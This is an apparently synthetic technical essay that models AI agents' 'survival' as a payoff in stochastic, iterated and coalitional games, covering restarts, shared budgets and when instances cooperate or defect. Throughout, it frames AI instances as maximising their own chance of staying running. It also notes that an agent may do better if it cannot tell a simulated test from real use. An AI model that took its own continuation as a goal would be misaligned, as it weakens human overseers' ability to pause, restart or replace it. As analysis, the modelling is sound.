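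Many existence proofs for equilibria in stochastic games rely on discounting, which gives later payoffs less weight, but a survival probability is not discounted. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, prove that an equilibrium exists without discounting if, roughly, play reaches states with no further reward within a bounded expected time, whatever the players do. Their equilibrium strategies depend only on the current state, and no player gains by switching, even to a strategy that uses the whole history. The budget game meets the condition because play ends with probability at least 1/2 on each day after the budget runs short. Much less is known about undiscounted games in general. *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2020) lists whether even approximate equilibria exist with any number of players among the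 hardest open problems in game theory.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's theorem also covers constrained games. In a constrained equilibrium, every player satisfies its own limits, and none can do better on its own without breaking them. Suppose the principal tells each agent to keep the chance of a collision at or below 10%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent then yields with probability 0.73 instead of 0.6, and its chance of finishing rises from 0.60 to 0.65. Each agent would like to continue more often, but it benefits because the limit also restrains its partner. However, the collision risk depends on both agents, so an agent can break its limit because of what its partner does.

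### Shared rewards, large groups and coalitions

In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, all agents share one reward, but each sees only part of the situation. In the standoff, the solution is for one agent to continue and the other to yield, which finishes 1.6 tasks on average. The model is the natural way to calculate a team optimum. It can also justify an agent risking itself, because the agent's reward includes the group's later success even if the agent fails.

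Learning such an act is harder. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) discusses robots whose batteries run out before their teammates' do. The usual method puts each failed robot in an absorbing state until the whole group stops, so that training can still connect its earlier moves with the group's later reward. This requires a fixed maximum number of agents, and once more than half have failed, most of the storage and communication goes to inactive agents.

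Stochastic games become unwieldy as groups grow. If each of 20 agents can be working, waiting, finished or failed, there are over a trillion combinations, not counting the budget. Evolutionary and population games avoid this by treating agents as interchangeable. In *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (2022), for example, the shares of agents using each strategy describe the whole population. But this leaves out the difference between an agent with a full reserve and one about to fail. *Dynamic Population Games* (2021) restores some of that difference by giving each agent a state that changes over time, and shows that the stationary equilibria match the Nash equilibria of a suitable ordinary population game.

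Coalitional game theory studies how to divide a reward so that no subgroup would rather leave. These divisions form the core, which may be empty. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (Bachrach, Meir et al., 2012) gives each agent a survival probability and values a group by the chance that its surviving members can do the job.

Unreliable members can make a group more stable. Suppose that any two of three agents can do a job worth 1. If none ever fails, two of them can always drop the third and share its part, so no split is stable and the core is empty. But if each survives with probability 0.7, a pair succeeds with probability 0.49 and all three together with probability 0.784. An equal split gives each agent 0.261, so any two get 0.523 between them, more than they could earn as a pair. This makes the third agent worth including as a spare. In this example, the core is non-empty whenever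 the survival probability is 0.75 or less. The model takes the survival probabilities as given, so it can't predict whether an agent will take a risk.

### Agents that others can copy, simulate or read

All these models were developed for players that are separate and opaque to one another. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes what changes when the players are programs.

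They begin with an example of how small private incentives can ruin a team whose members mostly want the same thing. Two agents each choose a quality level from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if they tie. At 7 and 7 both get 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. An agent also gains by dropping one level from any other tie above 0, and the only equilibrium is 0 and 0.

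An agent whose partner is its copy may reason that the copy will make the same choice it does. Under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the outcome, this is a reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under causal decision theory it isn't, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

The standoff shows how much depends on it. If both copies yield with the same probability *y*, each finishes with probability

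(1.6*y* − 1.3*y*²)/(1 − 0.5*y*²).

An agent that expects its copy to use the same *y* should choose about 0.82, which gives each of them a 66% chance of finishing, up from 60% in the Nash equilibrium. But the two copies still draw their random moves independently, so they sometimes collide.

Programs that can read each other's code can do better. In the simplest arrangement, each program cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own, so any change to the code loses the partner's cooperation. A more robust program for the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need its partner to be an exact copy. It cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations is about 100 programs long on average, and running it would draw on any reserve the agents share. Copying the partner's move also doesn't help in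 the standoff, where the good outcome requires one agent to yield and the other to continue. For that, the programs need something that differs between them, such as an instance number.

Being readable also makes an agent's commitments believable, which isn't always good. If an agent could prove it would continue in the standoff, it would get 1 and its partner would get 0.6. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) discusses the resulting commitment race, in which each side hurries to commit first, and if both commit to continuing, both fail.

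Simulation can give an agent a reason to be trustworthy when it has no other. Suppose agent A can lend agent B 10 units of reserve, which B turns into 30, and B can then return 15 or keep everything. B has no selfish reason to repay, so A shouldn't lend. But if A first runs a copy of B and lends only if the copy repays, B ends up with 15 units if it always repays and nothing if it never does. This works only if B can't tell the test from the real loan.

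Copying matters most for survival because it affects whether the end of an instance is a loss. Readable code and simulation affect survival less directly, by making promises to yield or share a reserve more credible.

### Keeping every function running on unreliable machines

Copies can also serve as spares. Kraus, Subrahmanian and Tas (2003), in *Probabilistically Survivable MASs*, ask where to place the agents of a multi-agent system (MAS) so that the system is most likely to survive when machines fail. Zhang, Manisterski and colleagues (2009), in *Computing the fault tolerance of multi-agent deployment*, develop the calculation for machines that fail independently. An agent here stands for a function the system can't do without, and the system survives if every agent has at least one copy on a working machine.

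Take two functions, A and B, and three machines that fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each machine has room for one function, so only one function can have a spare.

| Function with one copy | Function with two copies | Chance that both survive |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | Machines 2 and 3 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.846 |
| Machine 2 | Machines 1 and 3 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.776 |
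| Machine 3 | Machines 1 and 2 | 0.7 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.686 |

The best plan puts the function without a spare on the most reliable machine. The worst plan is less safe than using only the first two machines, which gives a survival probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If machine 1 had room for both functions, the planner could put A and B there, a second copy of A on machine 2 and a second copy of B on machine 3. The system would then survive with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.956.

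The results again depend on whether machines fail independently, which Kraus and colleagues don't assume. If a planner knows nothing about how failures are linked, the only survival probability it can guarantee is the lowest one possible under any pattern of joint failures. This is 0.7 for the best plan in the table and 0.9 for the plan with the larger machine. Zhang and colleagues consider such figures far too pessimistic when, for example, the machines are on different continents.

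Larger systems are hard to plan. Zhang and colleagues prove that calculating the survival probability of a given placement is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Finding the best placement is no easier. Suppose two machines never fail and their combined memory exactly equals what the functions need. The system is then certain to survive if the placement fits every function, and cannot survive otherwise. Finding a placement that fits means working out which of a list of numbers add up to a given total, which is an NP-complete problem. Unless that problem has a fast solution, every fast method will sometimes return a placement with no chance of survival when one that is certain to survive exists.

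The functions in this work don't choose anything, so they aren't players in a game. Conflict arises once they belong to different principals. If A is on machine 1 and B is on machine 2, a spare copy on machine 3 would raise A's chance of surviving from 0.90 to 0.97 or B's from 0.80 to 0.94. Both owners want the spare, but the whole system does better if B gets it. The planning method is also static and centralized. *Distributed algorithms for dynamic survivability of multiagent systems* points out that the machine running the planner may fail. A follow-up by some of the same researchers lets the agents redeploy themselves after failures.

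### What standard models handle badly

Most models fix the list of players in advance. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) instead rebuilds the game at every step from the agents and tasks present at that step. In its test case, firefighters leave when they run out of suppressant, and the game drops their payoffs too. A departed agent therefore gains nothing from what its colleagues achieve later, as under the "reward until failure" rule.

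There is still little research on such open systems. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight teams registered for a contest on them but only one submitted an entry, for a ride-sharing task. Nobody entered the firefighting tracks, where running out of supplies matters. The previous year's best firefighting entries did about as well as the best simple rule.

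The choice of model also depends on how agents return. *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations* (2024) distinguishes populations in which a new agent immediately replaces each one that leaves, populations that can grow or shrink, and fixed groups whose members take part at random and may rejoin. A service that restarts crashed workers from scratch resembles the population with replacements, while a team of instances that the principal pauses and resumes is closer to the fixed group.

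Modeling restoration from a saved state requires more than a "waiting" state, though. The restored agent may have forgotten a promise that its partner remembers. One log can also start two instances, turning one player into two with the same past. Suppose half of all runs restart once from a point just before a decision, with no memory of the first attempt. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a dispute over problems of this form. Some say an agent at that decision should assign a probability of 1/2 to its run never restarting, and others say 1/3, because runs that restart reach the decision twice. They add that either answer can lead to good decisions, depending on which decision theory the agent uses.

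Copies with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) calls this miscoordination and lists it separately from conflict. The problem doesn't appear in the usual team model because "agent 1" and "agent 2" can follow different plans. If two copies in the standoff can't tell which is which, the best plan they can both follow finishes 1.32 tasks on average, even if both care only about the total. With an instance number to tell them apart, they would finish 1.6.

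### A procedure for choosing a model

1. Decide who the players are and whose survival the payoffs measure. If nobody's choices affect who fails, calculate survival probabilities directly, as for the functions and machines above.
2. If all agents share one goal, use a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Require identical copies to follow the same plan unless something real distinguishes them.
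3. If goals differ, write down the single-step game first. A repeated game is enough if every round is the same and the relationship ends for everyone at once. If reserves change or a survivor can play on alone, use a stochastic game with as few states as possible.
4. Add a constraint if the principal sets a firm limit on risk.
5. For a group too large to track agent by agent, switch to a population game. To study how agents should divide a reward, use a coalitional game.
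6. Change one convenient assumption, such as a tie-breaking rule, independent failures or a fixed list of players, and solve the model again. If the prediction changes much, find out how the real system works before relying on it.

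## Solving the survival game between two agents

In the iterated survival game, two agents face the same danger *n* times. In each round, both agents choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the two choices together determine each agent's chance of surviving the round. If one agent fails, the other faces the remaining rounds alone. An agent's payoff is its probability of surviving all *n* rounds.

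The game goes back to *Cooperation in a repeated game with random payment function* (Eshel and Weinshall, 1988). In that version, the rules change at random and the players make a new decision each round. Under fairly general assumptions, every Nash equilibrium includes cooperation in some rounds that are Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wakeley and Nowak kept the rules constant, which made exact formulas possible, and compared always cooperating with always defecting. Salagnac and Wakeley then let each player switch once from cooperating to defecting, at a round it picks in advance.

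One example will do for the whole game. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma numbers from the first section and runs for 50 rounds.

| Chance of surviving one round | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | *a* = 0.97 | *b* = 0.94 | *a*₀ |
| Agent defects | *c* = 0.99 | *d* = 0.95 | *a*₀ |

Cooperating lowers an agent's chance of survival by one or two percentage points and raises its partner's by three or four. For example, an instance that shares a server with another might cooperate by using some of its compute to run checks that protect files they both need. The lone survival probability *a*₀ depends on how useful the partner was. It might be 0.8 if the instances catch each other's mistakes, or 0.99 if the partner mostly takes up memory.

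### From one round to fifty

For two cooperators, the chances of moving between an agent's three states in one round are:

| From | To: with partner | To: alone | To: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With partner | *a*² = 0.9409 | *a*(1 − *a*) = 0.0291 | 1 − *a* = 0.03 |
| Alone | 0 | *a*₀ | 1 − *a*₀ |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are two ways to survive all *n* rounds. Both agents may last the whole game, which has probability *a*^(2*n*). Or the partner fails in some round *i*. For that to happen, the pair has to stay intact for *i* − 1 rounds, then the agent has to survive a round that its partner doesn't, and then it has to survive *n* − *i* rounds alone. The probability is

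*a*^(2(*i* − 1)) × *a*(1 − *a*) × *a*₀^(*n* − *i*).

Adding this up over every possible *i* gives a geometric series, and the total chance of survival is

*a*^(2*n*) + *a*(1 − *a*) × (*a*^(2*n*) − *a*₀^*n*)/(*a*² − *a*₀).

With *a*₀ = 0.8 and 50 rounds, the first term is 0.0476 and the second is 0.0098, for a total of 0.057. Most surviving agents therefore still have a partner at the end.

The other pairs need only substitutions. For one cooperator and one defector, *bc* replaces *a*², and *a*(1 − *a*) becomes *b*(1 − *c*) for the cooperator and *c*(1 − *b*) for the defector. For two defectors, *d* replaces *a* everywhere. The results after 50 rounds are:

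| Agent's strategy and partner's strategy | *a*₀ = 0.8 | *a*₀ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0.057 | 0.378 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0.029 | 0.119 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 0.040 | 0.605 |
| Both always defect | 0.009 | 0.331 |

### What the lone survival probability does

At *a*₀ = 0.8, always cooperating beats always defecting whether the partner cooperates (0.057 against 0.040) or defects (0.029 against 0.009). Although each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the 50-round game is therefore a Harmony Game, without either agent having to reward or punish the other. Defecting makes each round slightly safer for the defector, but it brings forward the dangerous rounds that the surviving agent plays alone. Two cooperators stay together for 16.9 rounds on average, counting the round in which one of them fails, compared with 14.4 for a mixed pair and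 10.3 for two defectors. A lone agent then lasts only about five more rounds.

At *a*₀ = 0.99 the whole game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. A defector with a cooperating partner survives each round with probability 0.99, and so does a lone agent. The partner's failure therefore doesn't change the defector's chance of surviving all 50 rounds, which is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605.

For 50 rounds, the formulas give a Harmony Game up to an *a*₀ of about 0.916, Hawk-Dove from there to about 0.93, and a Prisoner's Dilemma above that. The type of game also depends on the number of rounds. At *a*₀ = 0.8, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma for up to four rounds, Hawk-Dove for five to fifteen, and a Harmony Game for sixteen or more. At *a*₀ = 0.9, it is a Harmony Game only for 38 rounds or more.

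These figures don't depend on each round being so risky. If every chance of failure is ten times smaller and the game lasts 500 rounds, two cooperators each survive with probability 0.060 when *a*₀ = 0.98, and an agent that defects on a cooperator survives with probability 0.044.

Wakeley and Nowak prove that cooperating with a cooperator becomes the better choice in a long enough game, whatever the single-step game, under two conditions. Two cooperators must be more likely to get through a round together than a mixed pair is, and more likely than a lone agent is to get through by itself. The number of rounds needed can be very large. In their Hawk-Dove example (the third row of the table of games in the first section, with *a*₀ = 0.9), it is 615. By then either agent's chance of still running is below one in a quadrillion, so the theorem has no practical use there.

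Long games can also undermine cooperation. With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5, *c* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.4, cooperating is better in any single round. But if a lone agent survives with probability 0.9, this Harmony Game turns into a Prisoner's Dilemma over enough rounds, because an agent is more likely to survive alone than with a partner, and defecting eliminates the partner sooner.

A modeller may also want cooperation to reduce an agent's chance of survival even when it is alone, for instance if the protective checks are built into the agent. In another of Wakeley and Nowak's examples, a cooperator gives up two percentage points of survival probability in every round, with or without a partner, so it survives a round alone with probability 0.78 instead of 0.80. Always cooperating is still better against either kind of partner in games of 32 or more rounds.

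### Why backward induction stops

So far each agent has had to choose one move for the whole game. An agent that can change its move will want to defect at least in the last round, when losing its partner can no longer hurt it. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where payoffs add up, that is enough to prevent cooperation, by an argument called backward induction. If both players will defect in the last round anyway, nothing they do in the round before can affect it, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that every Nash equilibrium of the game with a known, finite number of rounds leads to defection in every round.

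The reasoning holds only if today's move doesn't affect later payoffs once the later moves are settled. In the survival game it does, because today's move affects whether there will be a partner tomorrow.

Consider an agent whose partner always cooperates. Let *P* be its chance of surviving the rounds after this one if its partner is still running, and *L* its chance if it is alone. Cooperating now gives it *a*²*P* + *a*(1 − *a*)*L*, and defecting gives it *bcP* + *c*(1 − *b*)*L*. Subtracting one from the other shows that cooperating is better when

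(*a*² − *bc*)(*P* − *L*) > (*c* − *a*)*L*.

The left side is the loss from defecting, which is the drop in the chance that both agents survive the round times the value of having a partner afterwards. The right side is the gain from defecting, which is the increase in the agent's own chance of surviving the round times its chance of surviving the rest of the game alone. In the example, *a*² − *bc* is 0.0103 and *c* − *a* is 0.02, so cooperating is better once *P*/*L* exceeds 1 + 0.02/0.0103, or 2.94, which means that having a partner must nearly triple the agent's chance of surviving the rest of the game.

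The same inequality explains Eshel and Weinshall's result. When the rules vary randomly, some Prisoner's Dilemmas offer little gain from defecting but put the pair at considerable risk, and a player should cooperate in those.

Whether *P*/*L* gets to 2.94 depends on how much of the game is left. At *a*₀ = 0.8, for an agent that defects from now on, it grows like this:

| Rounds left after this one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
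|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P*/*L* | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.84 | 2.21 | 2.64 | 3.15 |

Defecting is better when five or fewer rounds remain after the current one. Cooperating is better when six remain, and in every earlier round, because the ratio rises with the number of rounds left. The best reply to a full cooperator is therefore to defect in only the last six rounds, whether the game has 50 rounds or 5,000, because the calculation does not depend on the game's length.

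Those six defections are worth little. They raise the agent's chance of survival from 0.057 to 0.060 and lower its partner's to 0.050.

As *a*₀ rises, a partner is worth less and the ratio grows more slowly. Above a certain *a*₀ it never reaches 2.94. To find that cutoff, suppose the agent goes on defecting against a cooperator for a very long time. Adding one more round changes *P* to *bcP* + *c*(1 − *b*)*L* and *L* to *a*₀*L*. If *a*₀ is greater than *bc*, the ratio settles where the two shrink at the same rate, at *c*(1 − *b*)/(*a*₀ − *bc*). Here that is 0.0594/(*a*₀ − 0.9306), which equals 2.94 when *a*₀ is 0.951. Salagnac and Wakeley write the same cutoff as a weighted average of *a*² and *a*:

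((*c* − *a*)*a*² + (*a*² − *bc*)*a*) / ((*c* − *a*) + (*a*² − *bc*)) = 0.951.

The cutoff is always below *a*, which is 0.97 here. A cooperating partner therefore has to improve the agent's odds by about two percentage points a round before it is worth protecting at all. Just below the cutoff, the number of final defections rises very steeply:

| Lone survival probability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.951 and above |
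|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final rounds in which to defect | 2 | 6 | 16 | 46 | 138 | all |

In a 50-round game, an agent at 0.95 would defect from the first round. A modeller who can estimate *a*₀ only to within a few percentage points can conclude very little about agents near the cutoff, though still a lot about agents that depend heavily on each other.

The agents defect at the end because they know when the game will end. Suppose instead that the game has a fixed chance of continuing after each round. At *a*₀ = 0.8, if that chance is at least 97.2% (an average game of about 36 rounds), the best reply to an agent that always cooperates is to do the same, so two such agents are in equilibrium.

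*High cost of survival promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2025) reports a related result for a game in which players collect rewards, rather than survival being the payoff, but an exploited cooperator is likely to die early. Always cooperating is stable if *x*/*z* > *T*/*R*, where *x* is how long mutual cooperation lasts, *z* is how long exploitation lasts, and *T* and *R* are the rewards per round for exploiting and for cooperating. If exploiting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3, a cooperative partnership has to last more than 1.67 times as long as an exploitative one. The mechanism is the same as when survival is the payoff, since exploiting a partner tends to kill it.

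### When both agents choose how long to cooperate

Real agents don't face a partner that is committed to cooperating, so the next step is to let both choose. Against a partner that defects in the current round, cooperating is better when

(*bc* − *d*²)(*P* − *L*) > (*d* − *b*)*L*,

or in the example when *P*/*L* is above 1.36. This is a much lower bar than 2.94. One cooperator in a pair raises the chance that both get through by 2.8 percentage points compared with none, while a second adds only one more.

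When the payoffs include future rounds, the type of game played in each round depends on *P*/*L*. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma below 1.36, a Harmony Game above 2.94, and Hawk-Dove in between, where each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

At *a*₀ = 0.8 both agents defect in the last round. One round earlier *P*/*L* is 0.95/0.8 = 1.19, and both defect again. In the third-to-last round it is 1.40, so one of them should cooperate. Working further back gives an equilibrium in which both agents cooperate for 43 rounds, then one defects in the last seven rounds and the other only in the last two. The seventh-to-last round is almost a tie, with a ratio of 2.940 against a threshold of 2.942. The more cooperative agent survives with probability 0.050 and the other with probability 0.0565. Both do worse than under full cooperation, where each would survive with probability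 0.0574.

Full cooperation also maximizes the expected number of survivors. The equilibrium falls short of that maximum by about 7%, a small gap for a game made of 50 Prisoner's Dilemmas. If both agents always defected, the shortfall would be 85%.

As in the budget standoff, two identical copies can't settle which of them takes which role. Salagnac and Wakeley look for equilibria in which both players defect in the same number of final rounds, but there are none in this example. If both defect in the last *n* rounds, for any *n* from three to seven, each would gain by defecting in either one more round or one fewer. They call such a range a stretch of disequilibria. In a 20-round game with *a*₀ = 0.86, players who repeatedly switch to the best reply end up alternating between defecting in the last four rounds and in the last eleven.

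A small change to the numbers reverses this. If *b* is 0.93 and *c* is 0.98, an agent gains less by exploiting a cooperator and loses more by being exploited. The threshold against a cooperator falls to 1.34 and the one against a defector rises to 3.25. The rounds in between are now Stag Hunts, where each agent should do the same as the other, and there is a range of equilibria. At *a*₀ = 0.8, it is an equilibrium for both agents to defect in the last *n* rounds, for any *n* from two to eight. At 0.86, the range is four to fifteen. Salagnac and Wakeley proved that if a player in such a game can't gain by defecting or cooperating for one more round, it can't gain by moving its switching point further either.

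The equilibria in a stretch aren't equally good. Each agent survives the 50 rounds with probability 0.055 in the equilibrium with two final defections and 0.047 in the one with eight. Two agents that start as full cooperators and keep switching to the best reply reach the equilibrium with two, while two that start as full defectors reach the one with eight. In both cases, neither agent can then do better by changing only its own strategy.

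Salagnac and Wakeley point out that players who could agree on joint changes could get from eight down to two. But if they could make any joint change, they would agree to cooperate fully, and each would then be tempted to defect at the end again.

Salagnac and Wakeley drew a million random sets of survival probabilities and kept those that were Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a pair of cooperators survives better than a mixed pair. When *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were between 0.9 and 1 and *a*₀ was between 0.7 and 1, one more defection was always the better choice in 23% of cases, 56% had a stretch of equilibria, and 21% had disequilibria. When all five numbers were drawn from between 0 and 1, one more defection was always better in 67% of cases, partly because a lone agent was then often better off. These percentages apply only to the model, but they show that the worked example isn't a rare exception.

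### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

The analysis so far assumes that each agent's risk in a round depends only on the two moves and on whether the partner is still running. The nearest evidence on AI agents is indirect, because it concerns failed tasks rather than agents that stop running. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined results on 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of the time a human would need for the task fitted the results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, just as doubling the number of rounds squares the chance of survival in a game with a fixed survival probability per round.

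Ord later concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5% and falls to 2.2% after 20 minutes because most of the hard tasks have failed, although no task has become safer.

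Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao reports that in METR's data, 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao's own estimates show no sign that risk falls within a task. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the estimates suggest either that risk rises or that human time is only a loose measure of task difficulty. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Lasting differences between tasks look likely, but how risk changes during a task is unsettled.

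Such differences matter a great deal in the survival game. Suppose *a*₀ is 0.61 in half of all games and 0.99 in the other half, and the agents don't know which. The average is still 0.80, but survival after 50 rounds is now:

| Agent's strategy and partner's strategy | *a*₀ = 0.80 for certain | *a*₀ = 0.61 or 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0.057 | 0.215 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0.029 | 0.074 |
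| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 0.040 | 0.319 |
| Both always defect | 0.009 | 0.169 |

The Harmony Game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma because nearly all the lone agents that survive do so in the safe half of the games, where an agent does better by defecting. Averaging failure rates over different tasks before solving the game can therefore give the wrong prediction. A modeller should instead solve the game for each kind of task and then average the results.

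The game also assumes that agents fail independently, which may not hold for agents on one server. Zhao gives shared infrastructure as one reason that runs launched together may succeed or fail together. Wakeley and Nowak mention a version of the game by Eshel and Shaked (2001) that allows for dependent failures by treating the probability that both players survive as a separate parameter. In the extreme case of a single shared shock per round, two cooperators both survive the round with probability 0.97 and otherwise both fail. At *a*₀ = 0.8, an agent's chance of surviving 50 rounds is then 0.218 if both cooperate, 0.045 if it cooperates with a defector, 0.062 if it defects against a cooperator, and 0.077 if both defect.

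With linked failures, the game is a Stag Hunt. Cooperating with a cooperator is much more attractive than when failures were independent, and the best reply to a full cooperator now ends with three defections instead of six. Each defection lowers the chance that both agents get through by three percentage points rather than one. But an agent that expects its partner to defect should now defect too, so it is more important that both agents expect cooperation from the start.

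The analysis assumes that each agent fixes its plan in advance, although an AI agent that can see its partner's actions could react to them. The equilibrium with two and seven final defections remains an equilibrium even if the agents may use any strategy, because an agent whose partner follows a fixed plan has nothing to react to except the partner's failure. Conditional strategies add further equilibria, some of them based on threats.

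The players also can't leave, which has odd effects when *a*₀ is high. As Salagnac and Wakeley observe, the best strategy in the model is then to defect early in the hope of soon being alone. An AI agent that would rather work alone could often just end the collaboration without waiting for its partner to fail.

In the basic game, a partner's failure only changes the survivor's chance of surviving each round to *a*₀ permanently. That may be about right for agents with separate budgets, but agents that share a budget can gain from a partner's failure because it leaves more for them. Suppose the leftover budget keeps the survivor's chance at 0.99 for ten rounds before it drops to 0.8. The ratio *P*/*L* then stays at 1 for ten extra rounds before it starts to climb, and the best reply to a full cooperator is to defect in the last 16 rounds instead of the last six, one more round of defection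 for each round at 0.99. A principal could remove this incentive by taking back a failed agent's unspent budget.

Restoration changes the game most, because an agent has little selfish reason to protect a partner that it will soon get back. Death is final in the biological models, but a hosted agent with a durable log can often resume. Suppose *a*₀ is 0.8 and, after each round that the survivor gets through alone, the failed partner has some chance of returning and cooperating again. If that chance is above about 10%, *P*/*L* never reaches 2.94 however long the game lasts, and the best reply to a full cooperator is to defect in every round. At 50%, the ratio levels off at 1.43.

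Reliable restarts may therefore weaken or remove the incentive to cooperate in the survival game, even though they make each failure less serious. The original game fits best when restoring an agent is slow or impossible, for example because nobody saves the log or a deadline will pass before anyone can restart the agent. If the agent's own failures are reversible too, survival after the last round is no longer a good score, since an agent could fail three times and still be running at the end. The model then needs a waiting state like the one in the shared-budget game, and a payoff based on the work done or the time lost.

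## Checking whether reciprocity holds when agents can fail

The agents in the survival game fixed their plans in advance. Agents that see each other's moves can also use reciprocity, where each cooperates only as long as its partner does. Reciprocity relies on the threat to stop cooperating in later rounds, so it weakens if one of the agents may fail before then.

### The standard condition

Two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs add up from round to round. An agent earns *T* = 5 if it defects while the other cooperates, *R* = 3 if both cooperate, *P* = 1 if both defect, and *S* = 0 if it cooperates while the other defects. After each round the relationship continues with probability *δ*, whatever the agents did. Both agents use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until either agent defects and then defects forever.

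The relationship lasts 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds on average, counting the current one, so an agent that keeps cooperating expects *R*/(1 − *δ*). An agent that defects now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which comes to *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the continuation probability must be at least 0.5. An agent that plans to defect in a later round faces the same comparison in that round, so the condition covers those plans too.

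The folk theorem extends this to other outcomes. If players care enough about the future, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that are jointly possible and that give each player more than the lowest payoff its partners could force on it. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows when cooperation is possible but not that it will happen.

Experiments with people support this. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of people cooperated in the first round if cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% if it couldn't. Under a stricter test, grim trigger must still be the better choice when the partner is equally likely to use it or to always defect. This raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 here, because an agent must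 also consider what it loses by cooperating with a defector. Even in games that passed the stricter test, only 56% of people cooperated.

The threat also works only on agents that look ahead. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) shows that agents that only predict their partner's next move and respond to it can be expected to settle near an equilibrium of the single-step game, which here is mutual defection.

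### When conduct changes the chance of continuing

Now let the relationship continue with probability *δ*C after a round in which both agents cooperate, and with probability *δ*D after any other round. When it ends, neither agent earns anything more. Grim trigger then holds when

*R*/(1 − *δ*C) ≥ (*T* − *P*) + *P*/(1 − *δ*D).

With the example payoffs, three times the expected number of rounds under cooperation must be at least four plus the expected number under defection.

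| *δ*D | Lowest *δ*C at which grim trigger holds | Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection when *δ*C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | any value |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | any value |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | any value |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Suppose cooperating protects both agents, as with the two instances that check shared files on one server, and the chance of continuing is *δ*C = 0.45 after cooperation and *δ*D = 0.2 after defection. Cooperating is worth 5.45 units and defecting 5.25, so the threat of punishment sustains cooperation. If the chance of continuing were 0.45 regardless of conduct, defecting would be worth 5.82 and cooperation would collapse. The danger of defecting partly replaces punishment as a deterrent, but it can lower the threshold for *δ*C only to 0.40, because a defector still collects its 5 units before it can fail.

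Suppose instead that cooperating is dangerous. The two instances might give each other write access to their files, so that a mistake by either can end both runs, with *δ*C = 0.75 and *δ*D = 0.9. Both values are far above 0.5, so a modeller who put either into the standard formula would conclude that reciprocity works. But cooperating is worth 12 units and defecting is worth 14. Mutual cooperation is still better for both agents than mutual defection from the start, which is worth only 10 each, but the threat of permanent defection is too weak because the agents are likely to survive longer when both defect. If *δ*C fell below 0.70, mutual cooperation would be worse for both than mutual defection, so they would gain nothing by sustaining it through reciprocity.

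These figures are based on the assumption that one-sided defection is no more dangerous than mutual defection. If an exploited partner always fails at once, the defector gets its 5 units and nothing afterwards. Cooperation then holds whenever *δ*C is at least 0.40, even if mutual defection is very safe. This reverses the prediction for the agents with write access, but only if a surviving agent can't earn anything by itself. Suppose instead that the survivor is likely to survive alone and expects to earn another 10 units. If cooperating agents only ever fail together, the threshold then rises from 0.40 to 0.80.

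### Expected failures and known end dates

In the earlier example, the relationship continues with probability 0.8 whatever the agents do. Future cooperation is worth 15 units and future punishment is worth 5, so an agent that defects loses 10 units if the relationship continues. Its expected loss is therefore 8 units, while its immediate gain is only 2.

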